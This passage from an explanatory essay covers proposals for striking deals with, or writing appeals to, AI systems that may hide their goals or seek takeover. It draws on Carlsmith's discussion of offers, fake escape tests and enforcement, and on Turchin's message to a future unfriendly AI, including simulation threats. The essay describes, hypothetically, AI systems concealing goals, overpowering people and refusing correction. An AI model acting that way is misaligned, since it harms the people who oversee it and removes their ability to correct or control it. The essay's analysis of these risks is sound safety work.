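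People may not know what to offer, especially to a system that hides its goals. They could offer things useful for almost any goal, such as computing power or a say in what happens to its copies. They could also save a copy of the system and promise to reward it once they had better tools for finding out what it wants. Making an offer might also reveal something about its goals. For example, an AI that has always claimed to want only to help its users might do something quite alien if given free use of a sealed computer.

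How much people would have to offer the system for its help depends on how quickly getting more stops mattering to it. If a small amount of computing power gives it most of what it wants, people would need to offer little. If it always wants more, it might demand a large share of the world's resources, and other AIs planning a takeover might compete with people for its help.

A promise works only if the system believes it. Carlsmith thinks a laboratory can usually guarantee a short-term reward on its own premises. A promise about rights or resources decades from now is much harder to guarantee, because it depends on future governments in a world that AI is changing rapidly. A well-informed system may be able to tell that a promise is true, but developers control most of what a contained system sees, and they test systems with invented situations, sometimes including false offers. Suppose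 nine out of ten past offers were tests and the system can't tell real offers from tests. It might put *c* at 0.1, and the offer would then raise the value of cooperating only from 80 to 81.9.

Carlsmith suggests building a record of honesty with the system and keeping one line of communication that nobody uses to deceive it. This limits the tests that developers can run, since a fake escape opportunity works as a test only if the system can mistake it for a real one. Developers would have to decide in advance which situations they would never fake.

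Enforcing a deal between people and the system is even harder, and the side that has trouble enforcing it changes as the system gets stronger. While people control the hardware, they can withhold what they promised, and the system has to rely on their honesty or on laws that bind them. Once the system can overpower them, they can't make it keep its side of the deal, and it will do so only if cooperating is still the better choice for it.

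Paying in instalments would help, because the system would always have the next payment to lose. Legal rights could work similarly. As Carlsmith notes, a right to own property is worth something to an AI only while a legal order exists to enforce it, so even rights given to every AI would favour those that cooperate. People could also pay for information they can check, such as proof that another AI is planning an escape. All these bargains depend on the system still having something to gain from people, which might not be true of a superintelligence with a decisive strategic advantage.

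### Messages written in advance

An appeal is easier to make than an offer and doesn't require anyone to be in a position to bargain. In *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin (2021) addresses a future unfriendly system and gives it around 40 reasons not to kill humanity. He expects any AI interested in improving itself to read what people have written about AI. He calls the message "the last level of our defense", for use when everything else has failed, and estimates that publishing it raises humanity's chance of survival by about 1 percent.

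His most practical argument is that keeping people alive would take very little of an AI's resources. If an AI that controlled a galaxy gave humanity a millionth of what it had, people would still have the energy of 100,000 stars. Killing them is also irreversible. An AI that spared people could change its mind later, but it couldn't bring them back if it killed them and then found a use for them.

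Turchin combines this with doubt about whether the AI's world is real. In 2007 Rolf Nelson publicly promised that if people ever created a friendly AI, it would simulate the unfriendly AIs they might have created instead and switch off any that destroyed their simulated humanity. An unfriendly AI that knew about this promise couldn't be sure it wasn't in one of the simulations. If sparing people takes a millionth of its resources, and it would lose everything by failing the test, sparing them is worthwhile as long as it thinks the chance of being tested is above one in a million.

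However, Turchin lists several reasons the AI may not believe the promise. A friendly AI may never exist, Nelson may have no access to it, and it may be unable to model the unfriendly one well enough. Nobody could make the friendly AI keep a promise that Nelson made. The unfriendly AI might also imagine testers who reward the opposite behaviour. Turchin answers that these possibilities don't cancel out, because the AI can reverse a decision to spare people but not a decision to kill them. This gives the AI a reason to delay killing people, though a weaker one if they can still interfere with its plans.

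Turchin admits that most of his arguments are weak and hopes that at least one will work. If each of 40 arguments had an independent 1 percent chance of persuading the AI, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 33 percent. But the chances are not independent, because the same AI will judge every argument, and if it sees through one appeal to simulations, it will probably see through the rest. Turchin's own estimate of about 1 percent is more realistic, and may still be too high.

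In some of the messages, Turchin asks the AI for obedience as well as mercy. He tells it that its goals may be a faulty version of what its makers intended, and that it should let them correct it because only they know the correct version. This would persuade only an AI that wanted the goals its makers meant to give it. One that just wanted paperclips would have no reason to accept the correction, and one that did care could learn what its makers meant and then stop deferring to them. Turchin addresses these messages mainly to a "Young AI" that has begun to improve itself but isn't yet superintelligent, when people might still be able to switch it off. If a superintelligence accepted only the argument that keeping people alive takes few resources, people would survive, perhaps very comfortably, but they couldn't stop it.
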